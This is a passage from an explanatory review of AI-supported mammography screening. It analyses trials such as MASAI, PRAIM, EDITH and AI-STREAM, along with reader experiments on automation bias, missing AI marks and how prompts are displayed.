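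Most of the AI's apparent advantage in finding cancers early disappeared at arbitration. One human reader and the AI had together flagged 73 more of the later-diagnosed cancers than two human readers had, but after arbitration the difference was 10.

### Cancers that arbitrators dismissed

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged, of whom 13 had cancers diagnosed at that screen, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had cancers found at the next screen. Warren and colleagues compared the AI's boxes with the tumour's location for 84 of them. The AI had boxed only the cancer in 24 women, and the cancer along with other places in 20. In four women with more than one tumour, it had found only one. In the remaining 36, the boxes the arbitrators dismissed marked something other than the cancer.

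The arbitrators had good reason to be sceptical, because they also correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 healthy women. Only about one in 26 of the flags they rejected belonged to a woman with cancer. Three quarters of the 93 women with cancer had previous mammograms, which the AI doesn't analyse, and the arbitrators may have dismissed some tumours because they had not visibly changed. The system also showed no scores, so a box that scored just above the threshold looked the same as one that scored far above it.

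Arbitration may have dismissed an even larger share of the cancers that the AI missed. The published percentages imply that the AI placed no box on 20 of the 352 cancers diagnosed at that screen. The first reader had recalled 17 of those 20. Only the second human reader had recalled the other three, so replacing that reader with the AI left them undetected. In the AI arm, arbitrators dismissed 24 of the 352 cancers. The AI had flagged 13 of those 24, so only the first reader had flagged the other 11. If this reconstruction is right, the arbitrators dismissed 11 of the 17, and only six of the 20 cancers that the AI missed ended in recall.

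Each of those 17 women was diagnosed after that screen, so the original arbitrators can't have dismissed any of them for good. The new arbitrators may have decided against recall for reasons other than the missing boxes. Tumours that the AI misses tend to be faint, and the arbitrators dropped 26 of the 352 cancers even when they had two human opinions and no AI. Some of the 11 may be among those 26. Only a comparison of the arbitrators' decisions on the same 20 cancers in both arms could show how much the missing boxes mattered.

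The two arms recalled 326 and 325 of these cancers, so whatever the cause, it didn't change the total much. Any extra losses among the cancers the AI missed must have been balanced by others it helped to keep.

The study could not test how replacing the second reader affects the first reader. The first readers had made their decisions years earlier, knowing that a colleague would read the same mammogram.

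### When the threshold no longer fits

An AI that decides alone needs a recall threshold, and the right threshold can change with the equipment and the women screened. Kelly's group also ran the system silently on 9,266 new examinations at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024, using thresholds set on mammograms from about 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers made the thresholds stricter, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. They suspect that newer X-ray machines partly explain the high initial rates.

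The problem was easy to notice because the AI flagged too many women. If the shift had gone the other way, the AI would have flagged too few, and the clinic would have seen less arbitration and a lighter workload. The missed cancers would have emerged gradually over the following three years. A stricter threshold can have the same effect, since some of the women it clears will have cancer.

### Prospective studies in Sweden and Scotland

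In ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI read the same women's mammograms, which allowed a comparison between one radiologist plus AI and two radiologists. According to de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers and recalled 4% fewer women. This is the best result for replacing a radiologist with AI in actual screening, but the 4% increase in cancers found is the number the AI added minus the number only the second radiologist would have found. A service could therefore find more cancers overall while missing a fair number that the second radiologist would have caught.

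De Vries's GEMINI study, at the Aberdeen screening service in 2023, kept two human readers for each mammogram. Reading and any arbitration took place without the AI's output. The researchers released that output only if the AI had flagged a woman whom the readers had decided not to recall, which happened for 1,345 of 10,889 women. Reviewers re-examined those mammograms and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the AI increased detection by about a tenth.

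When the AI missed a cancer, the mammogram still went through ordinary double reading, and no reader saw that the AI had failed to flag it. Using the AI this way increased readings by 6% and recalls by 11%. Most of the extra reviews took half a minute or less.

As in Warren's study, reviewers rejected nearly all of the AI's additional flags. In just over half of the rejected cases, they noted that the mammogram had not changed appreciably since the last one. Three years of follow-up for interval cancers will show how many of those 1,290 women had a tumour.

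Having the AI check after them doesn't seem to have made the readers in Aberdeen less careful. Their detection rate was 9.7 per 1,000 women, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study at the same service. De Vries and colleagues suggest that taking part in the study may have improved the readers' performance, though screening delays during the pandemic could also have raised the rate by giving tumours longer to grow. Seven months may also have been too short for the readers to start relying on the AI.

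In another simulation, the AI replaced the second human reader only when it and the first reader both decided against recall. If the AI missed a cancer that the first reader noticed, a second person still read the mammogram. At one of the more sensitive thresholds, this cut the workload by 37% and lost none of the 106 cancers. Another version also dropped the second person when the first reader and the AI both decided to recall the woman. At the strictest threshold, it cut the workload by 44% and lost one cancer.

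Losing none of the 106 cancers is encouraging, but that could happen by chance even if the true loss rate were as high as 3%. Combining the compromise with the extra review of AI flags would have found 10.4% more cancers than routine reading and cut the workload by up to 31%, depending on how many people do the reviewing.

### The EDITH trial

A much larger British trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), has now started. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported its launch in November 2026, at a cost of £10 million and with nearly 700,000 women expected to take part over three years. The government had announced the trial earlier. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* described plans to use five AI products at 30 sites.

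The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The University of Warwick and Cambridge University Hospitals run it, and Fiona Gilbert, who led CADET II, is one of its two scientific contacts. Each centre uses one randomly allocated AI product. Clinic days, not individual women, are assigned at random to one of three arms:

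| Arm | Human readers | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Two | None |
| Second reader | One | Reads after the person, to look for cancers they missed |
| Triage | One or two, depending on the AI's result | Reads first, and the readers know its result |

In all three arms, a third reader or a panel arbitrates disagreements. In the triage arm, all examinations with a very high AI score also go to arbitration.

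The second-reader arm matches the replacement design, in which the person reads before the AI's result is used. The registry entry doesn't specify whether arbitrators will see the AI's marks, or whether the first reader will know that no second person will read the mammograms. The absence of a second person might be hard to conceal when all the women screened on a given day are in the same arm.

According to the entry, at least two people will make the "final decisions about cancer detection" in every arm. That presumably refers to cases that reach arbitration. If one reader and the AI both clear a woman in the second-reader arm, no second person reads her mammogram under the design as described, and a cancer missed by the AI is most likely to go undetected in these cases.

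The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) explains that for a short time after a centre joins, before the comparison begins, two people will read each mammogram as usual but may take the AI's result into account. This lets them get used to the system, and it means that readers in the second-reader arm will have formed an opinion of how good the AI is before they start working without seeing its output.

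The main outcomes are the rates of cancer detection and recall. The researchers regard one more cancer found per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain and will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. They will assess interval cancers later, after more than three years of follow-up.

The outcomes listed in the ISRCTN entry don't include a separate count of cancers the AI missed. They do include "AI failure rates", which the entry doesn't define. The term probably refers to mammograms the AI can't read, for example because of implants, since the entry describes these elsewhere as a test failure.

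The overall detection rate won't show what happens to the cancers the AI misses. Each arm should have about 220,000 women and, at 8 cancers per 1,000, about 1,760 cancers found by screening. If the AI misses 6% of them and the first reader misses 15% of those, as in Warren's study, removing the second human reader would mean about 15 more missed cancers. Chance alone could easily change an arm's total by 40, and the trial is designed to detect a gain of 220.

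The trial may provide the data to answer the question by its end, because the researchers plan to run the competing AI products on its stored mammograms. If those include mammograms from the control arm, the researchers could identify the cancers each product misses and compare how many of them two human readers found with how many one human reader found when AI was the second reader.

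## AI that sorts cases and shows its marks to the reader

An AI's score can determine how many people read a mammogram, and those people can often see the score. If the AI misses a cancer and gives the mammogram a low score, it may go to only one reader, without a second who might have found a tumour that the first overlooked. The low score and the lack of marks on the image may also reassure that one reader.

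According to estimates based on Taib's experiment, of every 100 cancers that the AI misses, 8 to 21 more would go undetected if the second reader were removed, and another 11 to 32 if the remaining reader were shown the AI's output. The total number of extra cancers a screening programme would miss depends on how many cancers the AI gives a low score.

### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, the product in Gommers's eye-tracking experiment. Transpara scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see every score, but the software provided marks only on examinations scoring 8 or more.

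The researchers showed radiologists the scores to "introduce a beneficial bias" (Imaging Technology News, 2025). If radiologists know that cancer is rare among low-scoring examinations and more common among high-scoring ones, they should recall fewer healthy women from the first group and overlook fewer tumours in the second. Alberdi and colleagues similarly argued for letting readers treat missing prompts as evidence. Such a bias can help on average but still harm a woman whose cancer gets a low score.

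Few cancers that readers find get a low score. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* describes a test of Transpara on old mammograms, including those of 949 women with cancers detected at screening. Transpara gave 92.7% of these cancers a score of 10. A follow-up, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, reports that 26 of the 949 scored between 1 and 7. Both studies used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. The table shows MASAI's rules beside the Norwegian figures.

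| Score | Radiologists who read it in MASAI | What they could see | Norwegian screen-detected cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Score | 26 (2.7%) |
| 8–9 | One | Score and any marks | 43 (4.5%) |
| 10 | Two | Score and any marks | 880 (92.7%) |

Only cancers in the top row always lose both the second reader and the on-screen mark. Those scoring 8 or 9 also lose the second reader, but the screen may still show a mark on the tumour.

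MASAI's published rates imply that double reading found about 262 cancers in the control group. In the Norwegian proportions, about seven of those would have scored 1 to 7 and twelve would have scored 8 or 9. In Warren's study, three of the 20 cancers that the AI missed had been flagged only by the second human reader. At that rate, about three of these 19 would be missed without a second reader. If the low score then led the remaining reader to miss between a fifth and nearly half of the six or so remaining cancers that scored 1 to 7, another one to three would be missed. The total would be about five cancers in 53,000 women.

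This estimate is crude, because Swedish cancers may score differently and readers may behave differently when they know that cancer is rare in the examinations they are reading. MASAI's 44% reduction in readings implies that two radiologists read about 12% of examinations. The other 88%, read by one radiologist each, would have contained those 19 cancers, or about one in 2,500 examinations, compared with one in 25 among examinations scoring 10. In the experiments on rarity, readers missed more targets when only one image in 50 or 100 contained one.

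### What MASAI found

The trial's results are the most favourable evidence for any design in which readers see the AI's output. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives the detection rates in the table below. The rest comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which followed the women for two years. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

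| Measure | With AI | Double reading | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Ratio 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | Ratio 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 | |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 | |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | p = 0.031 |
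| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | p = 0.88 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers without recalling more healthy women. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women had shown a smaller increase, with a ratio of 1.2 that just missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

News coverage was less careful about the interval cancers. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, reports that AI reduced them by 12%, but chance could easily have produced the difference of about 82 cancers against 93. MASAI was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was acceptably close to double reading, and the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from a third fewer to 18% more (an upper confidence limit of 1.18), which is just inside that margin.

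The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation, because most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of screen-detected cancers divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had about 76 more screen-detected cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra tumours would presumably have gone unnoticed until the next screen or later, and finding them early raises the measured sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers. With the AI group's 338 screen-detected cancers and the control group's 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would have been 78.4%, which accounts for more than two thirds of the rise.

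Finding a slow-growing tumour two years early may still be worth a lot. Lund University, where the trial's leader Kristina Lång works, says the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But neither these cancers nor the higher sensitivity can show whether radiologists missed a few low-scoring tumours that they would have noticed without the AI.

### PRAIM: the "normal" label

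The German PRAIM study kept two readers for every woman, so a low score could at most reduce the attention they gave her images. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the screening of 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software, Vara MG, divided their examinations into three groups.

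The AI tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal", and radiologists using its viewer could see that tag in their worklist before they opened the images. The most suspicious 1.5% triggered what the company calls a safety net. A radiologist first read such an examination without help. If the radiologist judged it unsuspicious, the viewer displayed a warning with the suspicious region outlined, which the radiologist had to accept or reject. The remaining examinations had no tag or warning.

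The safety net's warning appears after the reader's first decision, as the marks did in early CAD. It can alert the reader to a cancer they missed, but not to one the AI tagged as normal, because only a high AI score triggers it.

Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. Some might have been found anyway, because only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer for 59% of the women in that group, and the other could have flagged the same tumour. A radiologist who expects a warning may also take less care over the first reading, as Du-Crow's volunteers did.

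After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same. More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, which also rose when clinics adopted early CAD.

However, radiologists in the AI group found fewer high-grade invasive cancers, at 0.6 per 1,000 women against 0.8 in the control group. The 29% difference was barely statistically significant, but it was one of more than twenty comparisons and could easily be due to chance. High-grade tumours grow quickly, so if screening with AI did miss more of them, many should appear as interval cancers during the two to three years of follow-up that Eisemann and colleagues plan.

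### Cancers tagged as normal

Vara also scored the control group's mammograms, but the radiologists reading them did not see the results in their viewer. This allows a comparison of how many cancers radiologists found, with and without the AI viewer, in mammograms that Vara tagged "normal". The table gives unadjusted figures calculated from the published counts.

| Examinations tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
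|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Eisemann and colleagues cite the 20 cancers as a sign that radiologists could still overrule the "normal" tag. But at the control group's detection rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36, or 16 more. We would expect such a shortfall if the tag had reassured them.

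The recall figures don't fit that explanation. If radiologists had been reassured, they should have sent fewer of these women to the consensus conference and recalled fewer, but they did neither. With so few cancers, chance alone would produce a gap of this size roughly one time in fifteen or twenty. The two groups also differed in who read the mammograms and where.

They also differed in a way the researchers had not planned. Radiologists could choose their viewer for each examination, and some chose after seeing the AI's tag. They often read all the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer, which could present them one after another, then switched to the older software for the rest. The AI viewer couldn't yet enlarge all four images together, and suspicious cases were easier to discuss if everyone had annotated them in the same program.

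As a result, the AI group contained more mammograms that looked harmless, and cancers were relatively concentrated in the control group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of only 8%. The 17.6% comes from weighting the data so that the two groups matched in their mix of readers and in the share of examinations tagged normal. The researchers ran several checks on this method. One was a sham comparison that should show no effect, and it estimated a difference of 0.8%. That is reassuring about the overall difference, but it doesn't settle the comparison of 20 cancers with 25, because a radiologist who noticed something odd on a mammogram tagged "normal" and switched to the other viewer would have moved that cancer into the control group.

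Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those without a label and 99 seconds on those in the safety net group. Some of this difference would exist without AI, because mammograms that look harmless take less time to read. PRAIM couldn't measure reading times in the control group, so the study can't show how much of the 14-second difference between normal and unlabelled examinations was due to the tag.

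Radiologists reading examinations labelled "normal" find a cancer in about one of every 7,700, and it is hard to stay alert at that rate. Eisemann's group calculated that if nobody had read those mammograms, the programme would have missed the 20 cancers found among them, but its adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, with 15% fewer recalls.

Other researchers have gone further, using AI to exclude some examinations from human reading. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports a prospective study of 31,301 women in which excluding low-risk examinations cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian simulation in which radiologists would do about 70% less reading and miss 2.7% of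 the cancers that screening had found. Excluding a mammogram from human reading removes the risk of automation bias, but it also means no radiologist can correct the AI's mistake.

Cancer would also remain rare in the examinations left after removing half of them. Jeremy Wolfe calculated that the share of women with cancer would rise from about 0.4% to 0.8%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). He wondered whether radiologists would nevertheless behave as if cancer had become much more common.

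### When a single radiologist uses AI

In countries with single reading, there is no second reader for AI to replace. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) reports a South Korean study of 24,543 women that tested AI as an aid to the only reader. Breast radiologists at six hospitals first recorded a decision without AI. The system locked that decision and then displayed the AI's marks and scores, and the radiologist made a final decision.

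The radiologists found 123 cancers before they saw the AI's output and 140 afterwards, while recalls barely changed (1,100 and 1,113). General radiologists, who don't specialise in breast imaging, read the same mammograms in a simulation that didn't affect the women's care. They found 95 cancers without the AI's output and 120 with it, and their recall rate rose from 6.3% to 6.9%. The AI alone would have found 128 cancers.

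This design shares the weakness of the early sequential studies of CAD. The 140 cancers found at screening were all in women whom the breast radiologists ultimately recalled. If a radiologist wanted to recall a woman with cancer but decided against it because the AI had marked nothing, her tumour would be missing from both totals unless it was found later.

Radiologists recalled an additional 17 women with cancer, but the total number of recalls rose by only 13, so they must have withdrawn at least four of their initial recalls. These women may all have been healthy. Chang and colleagues will link the data to South Korea's cancer registry to look for interval cancers, and expect to publish final results after 2026.

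A much larger American study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that 60 general radiologists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before their practices adopted an AI workflow from DeepHealth, and 4.99 afterwards. Their recall rate rose from 9.1% to 10.4%. The study's 35 breast specialists showed no significant change, and with AI the general radiologists did about as well as the specialists.

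In this workflow, if a radiologist did not recall a woman whose examination the AI had rated as suspicious, a breast imaging expert reviewed the examination. Like the German safety net, this review can catch cancers that the radiologist missed, but not those that the AI missed.

DeepHealth's *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same study, states that radiologists in the earlier period used older CAD tools, so the comparison wasn't with unaided reading. Those radiologists could already have been missing cancers because the tools failed to prompt, and the baseline would include those misses. The later period lasted only from August to December 2022, and the researchers, led by a DeepHealth employee, had no data on interval cancers or other missed tumours.

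### How both results can be true

This study and Taib's appeared in the same journal a week apart and seem to contradict each other. One found a third more cancers with AI, while in the other the typical reader lost 32 percentage points of sensitivity. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, accepts both results and argues that the person reading alongside the AI explains the difference.

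The two results could both occur with identical readers because they concern different cancers, though readers surely matter too. The 32-point loss applies to tumours that the AI missed, while the American increase is a total over all tumours, most of which the AI marks.

AI-STREAM's results for general radiologists show how easily a large gain can hide such a loss. The AI missed 12 of the 140 cancers. If the lack of a mark had cut the radiologists' sensitivity for those 12 by 32 percentage points, they would have lost about four. They would then have needed to find 29 more of the 128 cancers that the AI flagged to reach their actual net gain of 25. They had plenty of room to do so, because they found only 95 of the 140 without AI.

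Specialists have less to gain from correct marks because they already find most of the marked tumours alone. The absence of a mark on a tumour may also hurt their performance more, and there was a hint of this in the results of the British ImageChecker trial. These differences may be one reason why the American specialists did not improve significantly.

MASAI's total alone is also consistent with even bigger losses. If the radiologists with AI had missed all 19 cancers in the single-reading group that double reading would have found, which nobody thinks happened, they could still have reached their total by finding 95 extra cancers, instead of 76, among examinations scoring 10.

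The favourable totals show that such losses were smaller than the gains in these programmes, which matters most to a health service choosing between the two ways of reading. But a programme could reduce the losses while keeping the gains, and to do so it would need to know how large the losses are.

### What interval cancers can reveal

A tumour that a reader passes over because of a missing mark may turn up before the next screen as an interval cancer, so a rise in interval cancers after a clinic adopts AI would be a warning. MASAI found no such rise, and its upper confidence limit makes it unlikely that AI-supported reading caused a net increase of more than about one interval cancer per 3,200 women. The losses estimated above, about five cancers in 53,000 women, are roughly a third of that rate.

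Some of those missed cancers wouldn't become interval cancers, because a slow-growing tumour can go undetected until the next screen, where finding it counts as a success for the programme. Allegretto reports that Lång's team will also study the next screening round.

A count of the interval cancers that AI left unmarked is easy to misread as evidence that missing marks influenced readers. Google's system detected only 25.0% of interval cancers in the British data of Kelly and colleagues, and in Norway 60% of interval cancers had AI scores below 10. Readers had seen no AI output in either dataset. Most interval cancers after AI-supported screening will therefore have been unmarked even if missing marks never influenced readers.

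Better use of the AI would further raise the share of interval cancers that the software left unmarked. Suppose 100 interval cancers would have occurred without AI, and the software would have marked 40 of them. If readers act on half of those marks, 80 interval cancers remain, of which 60 are unmarked. The unmarked share rises from 60% to 75%, even though there are 20 fewer interval cancers.

To attribute an interval cancer to a missing mark, researchers need to know which marks the reader saw at the time. Running the current software on an old mammogram may produce different marks. PRAIM's software was updated ten times during the study, and three of those updates changed the AI models. Researchers also need to know whether the reader would have recalled the woman without the AI. An expert who reviews the mammogram later can show that the tumour was visible but, unlike the original reader,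 knows there is a cancer to find.

Lång told AuntMinnieEurope that her team is running the same AI on the mammograms of MASAI's control group and reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect. The researchers can then compare cancer detection rates among women with low AI scores in the two groups. Because MASAI assigned women at random, their tumours should be equally hard to find in both groups, so a lower detection rate in the AI group would be evidence of harm.

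There will be few cancers to compare. If double reading found 19 cancers in low-scoring examinations and AI-supported reading found only ten, a difference that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. Double reading also uses two radiologists who don't see the score, while AI-supported reading uses one who does, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of removing the second reader and showing the score. Separating the two effects would require a third group, in which one radiologist reads the low-scoring examinations without seeing the score.

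## Changing how and when prompts are shown

Clinics that keep the AI's marks on screen can still change when the marks appear, what they look like and what readers know about them. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on volunteers with no medical training. Only two of the experiments below included radiologists, one on prompts that appear on request and one on heatmaps.

### Searching before the prompts appear

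The makers of early CAD systems instructed readers to search the image before seeing any prompts. During that search, the marks can't draw readers' eyes away from an unmarked tumour. The psychologists who had studied prompts in combination with rare cancers later tested this order on 20 untrained volunteers.

Each volunteer judged 1,000 mammograms in two ways. In one condition, red boxes appeared with the image. In the other, the volunteers gave an answer, saw the image again with any boxes and answered a second time. A hundred of the images contained a pasted-in tumour, and the software marked 60 of these tumours with a box. It was right as often as in the earlier experiments.

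Volunteers missed 21% of the cancers when they searched before seeing the boxes and 29% when the boxes were there from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms. But searching first significantly reduced misses only for cancers with a box in the wrong place. It made no significant difference for cancers with no box, and raised misses on correctly boxed cancers from 6% to 11%. People may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given.

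Even the improvement is hard to interpret. Volunteers spent about 1.25 seconds on the first look and half a second on the second, so they can't have searched much the second time. The researchers think that a late box made people suspect they had overlooked something. Volunteers only had to say whether there was a cancer, not where, so if a box on healthy tissue led them to change their answer to yes on an image with a cancer, it counted as a hit even though they hadn't found the tumour. However, late boxes did not cause significantly more false alarms than early ones on images without cancer.

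Whether searching first helps overall depends on how many cancers the software marks. The published averages imply that searching first raised volunteers' detection of cancers without a correct box by roughly 15 to 28 percentage points, depending on how the researchers weighted the different kinds of case. It lowered detection of correctly boxed cancers by 5 points, so the gain and loss cancel out when the software marks about 75% to 85% of cancers. CAD marked 88% in CADET II, and at that rate these volunteers would have missed one to three more cancers in every 100 by searching first.

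Radiologists might behave differently, since they have years of practice at searching and more reason to reconsider. Gommers told AuntMinnie that her group was running more reader studies to find the best moment to show AI support. According to RSNA, she also hopes for "more selective use of AI support", with the AI's output shown only when it is likely to help. Readers would then have to learn not to treat missing output as a sign that the breast is clear, since it can mean only that the output was unlikely to help.

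### Prompts on request

In a companion experiment, the same psychologists let volunteers decide after each answer whether to check the software. The volunteers checked it on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. Most of the extra misses were cancers that the software would have marked if the volunteers had checked it.

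These volunteers had little reason to ask. Asking meant viewing another screen and giving another answer during a run of 1,000 images, and nothing depended on the result. The researchers discarded about 14% of all responses, nearly all because they came within a fifth of a second.

Readers in a Dutch experiment used the software much more. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation developed in Nijmegen, on which readers click on a spot they find suspicious. If the ImageChecker has a finding there, the finding's outline appears in a colour between yellow and red, with a malignancy score; otherwise nothing appears. Readers can't display all the marks at once, so false marks elsewhere don't distract them.

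The system is based on the idea that radiologists see many of the tumours they miss but misjudge them. Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with some skill in reading mammograms read 120 cases, with and without the marks. Forty cases had a mass that readers had missed at the original screening but that was visible in hindsight. Participants read half the cases first with CAD and half first without it, which deals with the order problem that weakens Taib's experiment.

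The table shows the share of cancers that readers located, averaged over recall rates of up to 10% among healthy women. In the last column, the researchers replaced the reader's own use of the marks with a weighted average of the reader's suspicion score from the unaided reading and the software's score. They counted the software's score as zero if there was no mark.

| Readers | Without CAD | CAD on request | Scores combined by formula |
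|---|---|---|---|
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The improvement from 25.1% to 34.8% was significant (p = 0.012), and average reading time hardly changed (84.7 seconds without CAD and 85.9 with it). Most of the gain came from the non-radiologists. The radiologist who scored highest of the four without CAD was the only reader who did worse with it, falling from 30.2% to 25.7%.

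The formula gives a missing mark a fixed weight, which is close to the rule Alberdi and colleagues wanted readers to learn. On average, the four radiologists would have done better with the formula than they did by judging the marks themselves. Four people are too few to establish this, and across all nine readers the formula did slightly, but not significantly, worse than their own judgment.

If marks are shown only on request, a reader who overlooks a tumour will not click on it and so will not see its mark. On average, readers neither reported nor clicked on five of the 41 correct marks.

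It may also make a missing mark more persuasive. The software had not marked seven of the 40 cancers. A reader who clicked on one of those seven and saw no mark could easily take that as a sign that the exact spot they were worried about was not cancer. The average over all 40 cancers can't show whether readers became less suspicious of those seven.

### Warning readers about the software

The psychologists who tested timing also tried to reduce reliance on the boxes through instructions. Of 40 untrained volunteers, half read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and half read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. This mild warning made no significant difference to misses or false alarms.

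Another 40 volunteers received stronger messages. One group was told to use the boxes. The other was told that the boxes were often incorrect and then instructed, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms on healthy breasts with a box. They did as well as the other group on correctly boxed cancers, presumably because they could not help noticing the boxes.

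Half the images in that experiment contained a cancer. When the researchers repeated it with cancer in 10% of images, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses significantly.

The table shows these results alongside those on timing. It compares each change with boxes shown from the start, except for the warnings, which it compares with a message in favour of the boxes.

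| Change | Misses, box on the cancer | Misses, box elsewhere | Misses, no box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search first, then see the boxes | More | Fewer | No significant difference |
| Boxes on request | More | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Mild warning | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Strong warning, cancer common | No significant difference | Fewer | No significant difference |
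| Strong warning, cancer rare | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

None of the changes significantly reduced misses on cancers with no box. With around 20 people in each condition, the experiments could have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but there are also reasons to expect little benefit. Learning that boxes are often wrong gives people a reason to distrust a box, but not necessarily to search harder when there isn't one. And when people search an image first and it then reappears without a box, they have nothing new to look at.

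The strong warning isn't practical, because no clinic would buy software and then tell its radiologists to ignore it. Also, no group received neutral instructions, so some of the difference may come from encouraging one group to use the boxes.

Training could be more specific. In an editorial on Dratsch's study, Pascal Baltzer of the Medical University of Vienna recommends continuing training, performance benchmarking and regular feedback for radiologists, according to Diagnostic Imaging. In her editorial, Clauser urged particular care with residents because automation bias could affect how they learn, AuntMinnie reports. A radiologist who has always worked with AI may have little idea how well they search without it.

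Teaching readers which cancers a CAD product tends to miss would be more useful than a general warning. In CADET II, however, the type that CAD was worst at marking made up only a quarter of the cancers it missed.

### Marks graded by strength

An all-or-nothing mark does not show how high the software scored a region. Another laboratory experiment tested whether showing the score helps. Fifteen untrained observers looked at six clusters of coloured dots and tried to find the one that was slightly redder than the others. Simulated software put either a grey ring around the clusters that scored above a threshold, or a ring around every cluster, with the ring's colour showing the score. Observers told targets from other clusters better with the coloured rings and took no longer.

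The advantage was weaker in a second experiment, in which targets appeared on either 50% or 10% of trials. Observers missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, whichever kind of ring they saw.

Grading the marks can help with an unmarked cancer only if places below the threshold are graded too. A third experiment included a version that graded only the marked clusters, which resembles AI products that print a score beside each prompt. Observers did better with these marks than with all-or-nothing ones, and not significantly worse than when every cluster had a grade. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from distinguishing strong marks from weak ones, which does not help readers find an unmarked cancer.

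Grading the whole breast, for instance with a colour map, could at least show that a tumour had nearly reached the threshold for a prompt. But a faint colour could also reassure the reader, as prompts with a score of 35 out of 100 may have reassured Taib's readers.

The simulation also made the software more helpful than it would be in a clinic. The software's score for each cluster was independent of the colours the observers saw, so the software and the observers made mistakes on different clusters. Real software and readers tend to miss the same tumours, so combining their results helps less.

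### The wording of a verdict on the whole image

The psychologists who had tested boxes and warnings also tested software that gives a verdict on the whole image, using 152 untrained volunteers in four groups. Each person judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and a third of the healthy images.

Two groups saw messages only on flagged images, either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". The other two saw a message on every image, with "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on unflagged ones.

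Across the four groups, volunteers missed more of the cancers that the software had not flagged than of those it had flagged. This gap was wider when every image carried a message, and wider with the definite wording than with "likely". The group that saw "Cancer Present" on flagged images and nothing on the rest had the lowest overall miss rate. False alarms were about the same in all four groups.

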